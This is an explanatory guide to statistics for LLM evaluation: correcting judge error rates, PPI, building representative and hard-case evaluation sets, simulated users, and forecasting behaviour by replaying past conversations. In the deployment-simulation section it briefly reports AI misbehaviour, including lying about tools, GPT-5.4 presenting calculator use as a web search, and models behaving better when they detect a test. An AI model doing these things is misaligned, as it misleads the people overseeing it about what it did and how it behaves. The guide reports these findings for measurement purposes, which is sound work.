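A judge can read thousands of conversations cheaply, but the correction is only as good as the team's estimates of TPR and TNR. The formula that Lee and colleagues use for the variance of the corrected rate has a term for each source of uncertainty:

variance ≈ [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

Here f is the flagged rate, n is the number of conversations the judge evaluated, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of good outputs and failures that the expert labelled. With 10,000 judged conversations and 40 labels of each kind, the 95% interval is about 9.3% plus or minus 8.4 percentage points. Lee and colleagues recommend a version adjusted for small samples, which gives an interval from 0% to about 16%.

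Over 95% of this uncertainty comes from the 40 good outputs. The judge passed 38 of them. The estimate would be 12.3% if the judge had passed 39, and 6.2% if it had passed 37. Labelling 400 good outputs instead of 40 would narrow the margin to about 3 points. For a fixed budget, a rule from Lee and colleagues suggests labelling nearly four good outputs for each failure in this case. An even split is better for estimating how many failures the judge misses.

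If the expert skipped the judge and labeled 80 random conversations, the margin would be about 6.4 points, smaller than the 8.4 points from the judge and 80 labels. Lee and colleagues work out when correcting the judge's rate gives a more precise estimate than the same number of random human labels. If the judge's TPR and TNR are equal and it can process unlimited conversations, both must reach about 93% when the true failure rate is 10%, and about 99% when it is 1%.

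They also tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. A judge may still be useful for tasks such as finding failures to read or checking the application after every change, but a team shouldn't assume that it measures the failure rate more precisely than a modest random sample labeled by people would.

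### When the correction breaks down

The formula divides by TPR + TNR − 1, so it becomes unstable as the judge gets closer to random guessing. It can also give impossible results. If the leasing judge flags only 4% of conversations, fewer than its false alarms alone should produce, the estimate is −1.3%. Teams often report this as zero, but they should also check whether their TNR estimate is too low or the judge behaves differently on current traffic.

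The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled examples as on everything else. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges this limitation. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the study then corrected rates across 65,704 pairs. The false-alarm rate is estimated from the three mistakes on dissimilar pairs, and a Wilson interval puts it between about 1% and 9%. If nearly all the 65,704 pairs were dissimilar, that range could mean between 700 and 5,900 false matches.

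The study estimated this uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on thousands of resampled versions of the data and reports the range of results. The bootstrap accounts for small samples but can't detect a higher judge error rate on unlabelled pairs than on labelled ones.

Comparisons between two systems are especially vulnerable to judge errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but raw labels from one judge put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased that gap to 33 points, with an interval that firmly excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so one set of error rates could not suit both.

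The leasing team takes the same risk if it measures its judge's error rates on the old assistant's conversations and applies them to a new version that writes differently. Measuring the rates separately for each version is safer but requires more labels. Even on mathematics questions, where the judge's J did not clearly differ between the models, the shared correction turned a near tie into an apparent gap of 8.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR, TNR and J with their intervals for each system, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between systems.

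### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, uses the expert's labels to measure the judge's net error directly, without estimating TPR and TNR. The expert labels a random sample of the traffic, and the judge labels both the sample and the rest:

estimate = judge's rate on the rest + (expert's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose the leasing expert reads 200 of 10,000 conversations, chosen at random, and finds 20 failures, or 10%. The judge flags 16 of those failures and 9 good conversations, or 12.5% of the sample. It flags 12% of the other 9,800. Since the judge's rate on the sample was 2.5 points too high, the estimated failure rate for the traffic is 12% minus 2.5 points, or 9.5%.

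A refined version called PPI++ gives the judge only as much influence as it has earned:

estimate = expert's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The method chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, which is about 0.6 here. The table compares the methods on these numbers:

| Method | Estimated failure rate | 95% margin |
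|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | 12% | ±0.6 points |
| Expert's 200 labels alone | 10% | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 9.3% | ±4.5 points |
| PPI | 9.5% | ±3.6 points |
| PPI++ | 9.7% | ±3.1 points |

The raw rate has by far the smallest margin of error, but it estimates the wrong quantity. With PPI++, the expert's 200 labels give about the same precision as 365 labels without a judge. Reducing the number of human labels further requires a very good judge. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a result that if a judge is only as accurate as the system it judges, such methods can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

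Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, and that the best-tuned PPI++ is more precise still. They tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, acting as judges, predicted the votes, and the researchers used a random 10% of the human votes as labels.

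The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. In some comparisons, the intervals from their raw labels never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits of the data. The Rogan–Gladen intervals did contain it, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, which made them nearly useless. The PPI++ intervals were much narrower, at 27 to 30 points. But each split had 41 to 49 labelled votes, and the standard formula gives 90% intervals of about 23 to 26 points from those votes alone, so judges this weak apparently saved no human work. A good judge for a specific failure mode should do better, because spotting a missed handoff, for example, is easier than predicting which answer a stranger will prefer.

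Lee and colleagues still prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because, unlike PPI, it works when failures are more common in the labelled set than in the traffic, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Suppose the team applied PPI to the test set of 40 failures and 40 good conversations, in which the judge flagged 34. The expert's failure rate there is 50% and the judge's is 42.5%, so PPI would add the 7.5-point difference to the 12% and report 19.5%, about twice the Rogan–Gladen estimate. A team that has collected extra failures to validate a judge should use Rogan–Gladen with those labels, or label a random sample and use PPI++.

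*Noisy but Valid* (2026) combines human and judge labels to test whether a failure rate is below a set limit, which is useful for deciding whether to release a new version. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an estimator that puts limits on how bad the judge can be, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a tool for small samples. All these methods depend on the human labels being right. If the expert's definition of a missed handoff has changed since the labelling, the estimate will reflect the old definition.

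### Should evals come before the feature?

Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend eval-driven development, which means writing evals for planned abilities. Husain and Shankar answer "Generally no" when asked whether to do this. They argue that LLMs can fail in endless ways, so a team that writes evals in advance will spend time on errors it imagined instead of errors that occur.

The two sides often have different tests in mind. Anthropic's evals are tasks with a defined result, such as the check on rescheduled tours. The leasing team could write that check before building any way to move a tour, and the assistant would fail it until the feature worked. Husain and Shankar allow an exception where the team knows exactly what success looks like, such as a rule never to mention competitors. The tour check seems to qualify, since it requires one tour on the right day.

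OpenAI uses the term for more than one practice. Its guide to the Evals platform compares evals to behaviour-driven development, in which programmers specify how software should behave before writing it. (OpenAI planned to shut down the platform on November 30, 2026.) But the example in OpenAI's *Eval-Driven System Design* starts with a small set of labelled shop receipts, which a new system will have to process. These tests precede the finished system but use real data, so Husain and Shankar's objection to imagined errors hardly applies.

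An LLM judge for a feature that doesn't exist yet is much harder to defend. Without outputs, the expert has nothing to label, so nobody can measure the judge's TPR or TNR. Failures the team could invent would only show whether the judge catches problems the team had already thought of.

Sources disagree about how much a team can know in advance. Anthropic points out that two engineers can read the same specification and expect different behaviour in unusual cases. They have to settle the difference when they write a test, and a team that waits may have to work out its standard of success from a system already in use. Husain and Shankar expect the standard to change once people read outputs. The study of criteria drift supports them for matters of judgement, but it gives little reason to delay a test of whether a booking is on the right day.

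Anthropic also differs from most product teams in that it often builds features that work only moderately well, betting on what models will be able to do a few months later. When a new model arrives, evals that had low pass rates show which of those features now work well. A leasing company gains less from this, though it could use such evals to check whether a new model can handle requests that the old one couldn't.

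The advice on pass rates is easier to reconcile. *AI Evals* warns that passing every eval probably means the tests are too easy, and suggests a 70% pass rate may be more informative. Anthropic separates capability evals, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression evals, which check that existing abilities still work and should stay near 100%. The tour test would start as a capability eval and become a regression eval once the assistant passed it reliably.

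Neither side compares teams that wrote evals first with teams that waited, and OpenAI acknowledges that definitive processes for product-specific evals "have yet to emerge". Until someone makes that comparison, it is reasonable to decide by how much work a mistake would waste. A mistaken outcome test wastes about an hour, while a judge built for the wrong failure wastes a hundred or more expert labels, so teams should build the judge only after the expert has read some real conversations.

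## How is an evaluation set built that matches actual use?

A reliable check still needs inputs to run on. Suppose the shop's team stores 300 customer requests and runs the assistant on all of them after every change. These requests form an evaluation set, and the meaning of the assistant's score depends on how the team chose them.

### Representative samples, regression sets and hard cases

A representative sample is a random draw from real requests, so its pass rate estimates how often customers get what they need. A regression set holds past failures that the team has fixed, so a falling score means something has broken again. A set of hard cases holds requests the assistant can't yet handle reliably, so its score has room to rise when a new version is better.

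The same assistant could score 86% on the representative sample, 99% on the regression set and 35% on the hard cases. The 99% doesn't show how common failures are, because the regression set is made up of past failures. A new fault that affects one customer in ten wouldn't lower it unless the fault also affected an old case. The 35% depends on how difficult the chosen cases are. Swapping ten of them for harder ones would lower the score without changing what customers experience. Weighting can't correct either figure, just as it can't correct counts from traces that an agent chose.

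OpenAI gives the same warning about some of its safety tests, which it built around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. It states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. *AI Evals* recommends a repeatable set that covers important workflows and confirmed failures, and Husain and Shankar say such sets often grow to 100 or more examples. It is sensible to run this set after every change, but its pass rate doesn't estimate how often the application works for users either.

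A hard case, such as the leasing assistant's tour test, can later "graduate" to the regression set, in Anthropic's term. The team can also copy a failure from the representative sample into the regression set, but should leave the original in the sample, because removing failures would make the pass rate too high.

### Drawing the representative sample

The team first decides whose requests the score should describe, and from which period. A sample from December will contain more requests about gifts and late parcels than one from March. Excluding certain kinds of request can also make the sample unrepresentative. The scientific-agent company K-Dense built *K-Bench* from a random draw of 200 sessions out of about 18,000, keeping each user's first message word for word with its attachments. In the final set, 70% of the requests came with at least one file, so leaving out requests with attachments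 because they are awkward to store would have removed most of what these users send.

Next, the team removes duplicates, such as a message that the shop's app sent again after a time-out. It doesn't count identical messages from different customers as duplicates. If 300 of 10,000 conversations open with "Where is my order?", keeping only one would cut a common request from 3% of the conversations to almost nothing. To save running costs, the team can keep a few of them and give each a larger weight.

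The team then stratifies the traffic by type of request. Suppose it draws 100 cases of each:

| Type of request | Share of traffic | Pass rate | Share × pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 70% | 95% | 66.5% |
| Cancellations and returns | 25% | 70% | 17.5% |
| Damaged goods | 5% | 40% | 2.0% |
| All requests | 100% | | 86.0% |

Weighting each pass rate by its category's share of the traffic, as with flagged and unflagged traces, gives 86%. The unweighted mean of the three pass rates is 68%, because it gives damaged goods a weight of one third when they make up a twentieth of the traffic. Counting passes across all 300 cases leads to the same error.

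Drawing equal numbers loses little precision. The 95% margin around the overall 86% is about 3.8 points, compared with 3.9 points for 300 cases drawn at random from all the traffic and 3.5 points for a split that follows the shares (210, 75 and 15). The margin for damaged goods alone is about 10 points with 100 cases and 25 points with 15. If the team cared only about the overall figure, it would make the number of cases in each type proportional to w√(p(1 − p)), where w is the type's share of the traffic and p its pass rate. That gives roughly 157, 118 and 25 cases and a margin of 3.3 points.

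The shares are estimates too, unless the software records the type of every request. If 15 of 300 randomly chosen conversations concern damaged goods, the true share could be from about 3% to 8%. If it were 8%, and the share of order-status requests were lower by the same amount, the overall pass rate would be 84% instead of 86%.

The team should report the pass rate for each type of request as well as the weighted overall rate. Raising the pass rate for damaged goods from 40% to 80% adds only two points to the overall rate. A team that tracked only the overall rate might never make this improvement, even though customers with damaged goods are probably the shop's unhappiest.

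### Turning a request into a test case

A stored message needs more information before it can be used as a test. *RealClawBench* (2026) rebuilds real sessions between developers and a coding agent as test cases with four parts: an instruction that makes sense on its own, a cleaned copy of the files as they were at the start, an automatic check of the result, and labels for sorting the cases into groups. The shop's test cases need the same parts, including a test account with the same orders as the customer's.

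Some requests drop out at this stage, and rarely at random. *RealClawBench* keeps a session only if its builders can work out what the user wanted, reconstruct the files, check the result and release the content safely. *K-Bench* kept only requests that ran to completion with all nine of the models it compared, partly because several models decline some requests on safety grounds. This removed 22 of the 200 requests. The rule made the comparison fair, but the scores leave out requests that a model refused, which users would notice. A team should count the requests lost from each type to see whether any type has largely disappeared.

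Anthropic advises writing tasks so clearly that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and keeping a reference solution that passes every check to prove that the task is solvable. For a representative sample, the team should make the rule for passing clear but leave the requests as users wrote them, since real requests can be ambiguous. If a customer with two orders writes "cancel my order", the team should specify that the assistant passes if it asks which order she means.

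Finally, the team sets some cases aside as a hidden set for checking changes after tuning. All requests from one customer should go on the same side of the split, and so should near-identical requests from different customers. Otherwise a prompt tuned on the visible cases will also do well on hidden ones that closely resemble them, and the hidden score will be too high. The team also has to store each case's type, the shares and the period with the set, because without them somebody will later average the 300 results and report 68%.

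### Cases chosen because today's model fails them

In Anthropic's guidance of September 2026, Martin warns against building a set of hard cases by simply collecting whatever the current assistant gets wrong. Models have uneven abilities, so a set of one model's failures may measure that model's quirks more than the real difficulty of the work.

Such a set also makes comparisons between models unfair. Suppose two models each handle 90% of the shop's requests, their failures are unrelated, and neither varies from run to run. On 100 requests that the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one scores about 90%. The team would see a large improvement even though the new model serves customers no better. Now suppose instead that the old model's failures are random, with every request failing one time in ten. The old model will then score about 90% when the team reruns the 100 failures,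 and the team will attribute the gain to whatever it changed in the meantime.

Martin recommends choosing cases that a person judged hard, and including each one only if the team can say why it is hard. He also recommends including specific failures from traffic, bug reports and support tickets. Those failures belong in a regression set, which checks only whether a particular problem has come back. They are misleading when the team uses them to measure how much better one model is than another.

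A hard set should also be hard because of the tasks themselves, not because of flaws in how they are written or graded. According to Martin, stronger models and more thinking time should raise the score, and if they don't, the usual cause is ambiguous tasks or a faulty grader. A task that models fail on every run is often impossible. Anthropic gives an example from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In some tasks, METR told agents to reach a stated score, but they passed only if they exceeded it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

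Martin also warns that users sometimes try only what they expect to work, so a set drawn only from real traffic may contain mostly easy cases. Whether this is a problem depends on the set's purpose. If the shop's customers mostly ask where their parcels are, a sample full of such questions correctly describes how the assistant serves them today. It can't show how the assistant would handle requests that customers currently make by phone. A separate set of hard cases can test those requests, but mixing them into the sample would distort the estimate of current performance. Martin gives no measurements to support either warning.

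### Testing when to act and when not to

Drawing on its work on Claude, Anthropic advises including cases in which an agent should not search the web. The team wanted the model to search for the weather but answer "who founded Apple?" from memory. Anthropic says finding this balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the eval.

Anthropic advises against sets in which one kind of case heavily outnumbers the other, but real traffic is often lopsided. Suppose the set holds 100 questions that need a search and 100 that don't, and the model gets 95% of the first group and 70% of the second right. The plain average is 82.5%. If only 20% of users' questions need a search, the pass rate for users is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%. The equal split works well for learning about both kinds of mistake, as long as the team weights the results by actual use before describing them as users'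 experience.

### Sets built from real conversations

Researchers outside the large AI companies had few real conversations to work with until LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat each released about a million. WildBench took challenging tasks from such logs and scored the answers against a checklist for each task. Arena-Hard automated the selection, using a program to pick hard, open-ended prompts from WildChat and Chatbot Arena, and measured how well the resulting set separated models from one another. Because a request that every model handles well doesn't separate them, a set chosen this way will contain too few easy requests to match actual use.

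Both of these benchmarks grade a single reply from a general assistant. Newer sets cover work that agents carry out, and their builders have had to choose between realistic inputs and dependable grading. *RealClawBench* favours dependable grading, whereas *K-Bench* keeps users' requests unedited and therefore has no correct answers to grade against. Three LLM judges score the work out of 10, where 8 means that a scientist would accept it with minor edits. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, 8.04 (interval 7.80 to 8.23), but two of the three judges put Claude Opus 5 first. The judges otherwise ranked the models fairly consistently, but the number of models that reached 8 was zero, one or two depending on the judge. The models also ran without K-Dense's own databases or added instructions, so the scores measure how well the models handle requests from K-Dense's users, not how well its product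 does.

*Cookie-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models build web pages, combines 514 requests from real traffic with 486 that people wrote for the test, because the traffic covered rare kinds of request poorly. The additions help test rare skills, but an average over all 1,000 requests gives those skills more weight than they have in real use. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) gives a model random samples from real logs and has it write similar scenarios, so that the scenarios follow the logs' distribution without exposing anyone's data. A team that does this should still check that the new scenarios have the same mix as the logs, since a model can imitate each example well and still get the proportions wrong.

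### Answering last month's conversations with next month's model

Large samples of real conversations can also help predict how a new model will behave before anyone uses it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company removes an old model's answer from a past conversation and has a candidate model write a new one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the details.

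The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and keep each conversation up to that point. The candidate model writes the next answer. An automated audit searches the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model then measures how often each known kind occurs, using instructions fixed in advance. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic and compare its results with the forecast. A team with a new prompt for the shop's assistant could follow the same steps.

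Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or producing forbidden sexual content. For GPT-5.4, they froze the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the software after the release. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a forecast for a misbehaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 would typically be about 7 or 15.

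The researchers compared forecasts from random conversations with forecasts from OpenAI's challenging prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison is a rare test of Martin's warning about choosing cases by past failures. Among misbehaviours whose real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, forecasts from random conversations got the direction of the change right in 12 of 13 cases, while those from the challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13, about what chance would give. The Wilson intervals overlap because there are so few cases (67% to 99% and 29% to 77%), so this is moderate evidence that a set of past failures is a poor guide to what users will encounter.

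Williams and colleagues also tried a much simpler forecast, which was harder to beat. It assumed that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but no better on average. Among the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer for 8. A forecast is most valuable for these larger changes, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change. A simulation has more to offer a team that is switching models than one that has changed a single line of a prompt, which may learn little about overall rates.

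The largest forecast error was a factor of 21, for how often GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own traffic and compared the result with its actual behavior. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real settings. With a perfect copy of the real setting, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what users asked for caused less of the error over these few months.

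Tools are the hardest part of the setting to copy. If the shop's new assistant answered last month's messages with live tools, it would cancel real orders. In an experiment with its own coding agents, OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' responses. When a GPT-5.4 judge was given a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulation 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model could consult the original conversation, the code from that time, past tool results and read-only connections to outside services. For the shop, a copy of the order database from when the customer wrote would serve the same purpose.

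Using real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to recognise, which matters because a model may behave better than usual when it detects a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of cases in traditional evals.

The method can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. The shop's limit is far higher because it has 10,000 conversations a month, and seeing no failures in that many rules out only rates above about 3 in 10,000. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and correct for this with weights. This would help with known risks, but not with failures that only a new feature makes possible, because no past conversation uses the feature.

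### When the new system would have answered differently

OpenAI's method regenerates one answer at a time. Replaying a whole conversation is riskier, because the customer's later messages respond to what the old assistant wrote. Suppose the old assistant cancelled the wrong order and the customer replied, "No, the headphones!" A new assistant might cancel the headphones order straight away, and then receive a complaint about a mistake it never made. If the team instead tests only the answer after the complaint, the new assistant has already seen the customer's correction, so the team can't tell whether it would have made the same mistake.

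*CONFETTI* (2025) tests each turn of a conversation with the correct earlier turns already in place. It warns that this borrowed context may inflate a model's scores on later turns, because the model can pick up the style of the earlier turns or learn from them which tool calls belong together.

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the borrowed context matters, using a benchmark of 490 scenarios in which a simulated user reveals or changes requirements over several messages. In one, a beginner's inventory spreadsheet grows into a system for several shops with barcode scanning and demand forecasts, and the user then asks for a plan to build it within two months. A model passes this scenario if it recognises that the plan is unrealistic.

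On 200 matched tests, models passed 36.5% of the time with a simulated user who responded to them, 35.0% with recorded user messages, and 32.5% when they wrote only the final answer after a recorded conversation. Those averages are close enough that chance could explain the differences. The results for individual models were much less stable. Chen and colleagues took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, and swapped the conversations:

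| What the model received | Failure became a pass | Pass became a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The other model's user messages | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| The other model's whole conversation, up to the final answer | 62.5% | 60.4% |

When a model instead reused its own conversation, the result changed in only 3.6% of cases when it reused only the user messages, and in none when it reused the whole conversation. A replayed conversation can therefore make a new assistant look more like the old one than it is. The size of the effect is less certain because each pair started with opposite results, so any change counted as a move towards the other model. Reusing a model's own conversation also doesn't show how often a completely fresh one would have changed the result.

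Putting everything into one message doesn't solve the problem, because it can hide failures that occur over a conversation. When Chen and colleagues gave models all the facts and the final question at once, the models solved many scenarios they had consistently failed in conversation. In the spreadsheet example, a model that sees all the demands together is more likely to object than one that has already agreed to each of them.

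Williams and colleagues, by contrast, found no meaningful improvement in early experiments from simulating several turns instead of one. The two results are compatible because OpenAI was estimating how often certain faults appear in a single answer, using old and new models from the same series, while *TurnFlow* compares models from different companies on a decision that depends on the whole conversation. For the shop, regenerating single answers is a reasonable way to check for false confirmations after a small change, but a poor way to find out whether a different model would resolve more complaints by the end of the conversation.

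*MultiTurnRoute* (2026) uses both recorded and simulated conversations to test routers, programs that choose which model should answer each message. One part replays 3,996 recorded conversations. Nine models have already answered every turn, so routers can be compared without generating new answers. In the other part, a simulated user reads each answer and writes the next message.

### What simulated users add and distort

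Simulated users, such as the model that plays the customer in τ-bench, can react to new answers, unlike recorded conversations. They can also repeat the same task as often as the team likes, but they behave differently from people.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models were easier customers than people because they volunteered more information, stayed polite and complained less when something went wrong. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%.

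Telling the simulator to act more like a person didn't fix this. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The people in the study also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check, which compares the final database with the expected one. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful. Zhou and colleagues see this as a weakness of the check, which can't distinguish a correct refusal from other outcomes. But a customer who receives a false confirmation would also report success, so the disagreement doesn't show which verdict was right.

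Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the choice of user simulator alone can change a result. With GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A team that switches simulators between two versions of its assistant could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the assistant.

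Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those where the agent never succeeded with a simulated user to those where it always did, so its average success rate with simulated users was 50% by design. Its average was close to that with speakers of Standard American English, at 50.6%, but only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the simulation overestimated success for the second group by more than 10 points.

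They also report that simulated users make the hardest tasks look too hard. The agent failed all five attempts at these tasks with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Some of that gap comes from how the tasks were chosen, since a success rate of zero can only stay the same or rise. On the tasks where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Selection explains that drop less easily, though three tasks are a small basis for a general claim.

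Participants in both studies were playing a role, and someone who has actually lost a parcel may be even less patient. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. A team can also compare its simulator with its own logs. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) gives a simulator the goals of real WildChat users and measures how much the resulting conversations differ from the real ones. It uses the difference between real users with similar goals as a baseline, so that ordinary variation among people isn't mistaken for a fault in the simulator.

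### How sets age

A representative sample reflects usage during the period it came from. Suppose the shop starts selling furniture, which often arrives damaged, and the shares in the earlier table change from 70%, 25% and 5% to 55%, 30% and 15%. With the same pass rates for each type, the overall rate falls from 86% to 79%, although the assistant hasn't changed. If the team recorded the type of each case, it can calculate the new rate by reweighting the existing results, without running more tests. Reweighting can't account for kinds of request that the set doesn't contain, such as questions about assembling a wardrobe, so the team also has to sample new cases.

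Old conversations may remain useful where people's habits have not changed. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated OpenAI's simulation with about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. For recent models, the estimates were on average within about a factor of three of the real rates. Williams and colleagues put the average error at a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic. But Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tool use as for the others. WildChat's conversations are mostly short and contain little tool use.

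It is hard to decide from such results how often to refresh an evaluation set. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than it changed with the next model, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during that time. They drew conversations from a long period and later thought that the most recent ones might have been better. A shop with strongly seasonal business may also want to include conversations from the same month of the previous year.

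Hard cases become easier as models improve. Anthropic points to SWE-bench Verified, where the best scores rose from 30% to over 80% within a year. When scores are near the top, only the most difficult tasks remain unsolved, so a large improvement in ability adds little to the score. Qodo, which makes code review tools, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its single-step tests missed the model's gains on longer tasks. OpenAI introduced its difficult production prompts because its earlier safety tests had become relatively saturated. Replacing easy cases with current failures leaves room for scores to improve again, but it also brings back the problem that Martin describes.

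A high score on a representative sample is no reason to replace the sample. If the assistant handles 98% of users' requests correctly, the score should be 98%, and adding harder cases would make it understate how well the assistant performs in actual use.

The team must rewrite or retire some cases regardless of their score. If the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, for example, an answer that used to pass becomes wrong. The same applies to cases about features that no longer exist. Regression cases that have passed for a year can run once a month instead of after every change, which keeps routine runs smaller while still guarding against regressions. Someone has to be responsible for this work. Anthropic found it most effective for a dedicated team to maintain the shared software while product teams and experts contribute most of the tasks.

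Each time the sample is replaced, new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Suppose the old version of the shop's assistant scored 86% on the old sample, and the new version scores 83% on a new one. The team can't tell from these scores whether the assistant got worse or the requests got harder, so it should also run the old version on the new sample. If the old version scores 79% there, the assistant has improved by four points and the requests have become harder. The team has to do this while the old version still works, which may not be for long if it depends on a model that the supplier is about to withdraw.

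## What can a team do without real inputs, or when it may not read them?

Before launch, a team has no logs from which to draw an evaluation set, so it has to invent requests or collect them from future users. After launch, developers may not be allowed to read the logs. For example, a clinic's assistant may have thousands of real conversations that privacy rules let only the medical staff read.

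### Inventing requests for a recipe assistant

*AI Evals* warns that asking an LLM to "give me test queries" produces generic, repetitive ones. Suppose a team about to launch a recipe assistant uses this prompt. The prompt doesn't specify how the queries should differ, so the model mostly writes the most typical ones, such as requests for quick weeknight dinners and ideas for leftover chicken. Running the prompt again mostly produces more of them.

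The structured alternative starts with dimensions, the ways requests can vary. For the recipe assistant, *AI Evals* suggests dietary restriction (vegan, gluten-free or none), cuisine (Italian, Asian or comfort food) and complexity (simple, multi-step or edge case). The team should pick dimensions it expects to cause failures. If the team has no idea which dimensions those are, it can use the assistant heavily or ask friends to try the assistant.

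Next, someone writes about 20 combinations by hand, such as (vegan, Italian, multi-step). These three dimensions allow only 27 combinations, but adding two more with three values each would make 243, so a model then extends the list. The model can propose combinations directly, which tend to be realistic but miss rare cases. Or a program can list every combination and a model can remove the implausible ones. This guarantees coverage and works best when most combinations make sense.

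A separate prompt then turns each combination into a request. Separating the steps avoids repetitive phrasing and leaves a record of what each request should test. Someone still has to check that each request matches its combination. In the example from *AI Evals*, (vegan, Italian, multi-step) becomes a request for a dairy-free lasagne that the cook can prepare a day ahead. A dairy-free lasagne can contain beef, so an assistant that suggested a lasagne with beef would have answered the request correctly, but a check for vegan recipes would wrongly fail it.

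Finally, the team runs the requests through the whole application and reads the traces as it would real ones. Before this step, as before adding automatic checks, the team should fix obvious gaps, such as a prompt that doesn't mention dietary restrictions. Martin also recommends basing synthetic cases on a few real examples.

### What invented requests cannot show

A team can use synthetic requests to find failures, but not to measure how common they are in real use. Suppose the recipe assistant fails 30% of vegan requests and 2% of all others. If a third of the synthetic requests are vegan, the overall failure rate in the test is about 11%. If only 3% of real requests are vegan, the failure rate for users will be about 2.8%. The team can reweight the results once it knows the real shares, but the estimate will still be wrong if the synthetic vegan requests are easier or harder than the real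 ones.

According to *AI Evals*, synthetic data is least reliable for specialist documents such as legal filings and medical records, for languages and dialects with little training text, and for groups of users that the training data underrepresents. This advice is based on experience rather than measurements, but Seshadri and colleagues provide some evidence on the last of these. They compared an agent's success rate with people to its success rate with simulated customers. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the two rates differed by an average of 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, and by 18.9 points both for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for participants in India.

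### How synthetic requests compare with real ones

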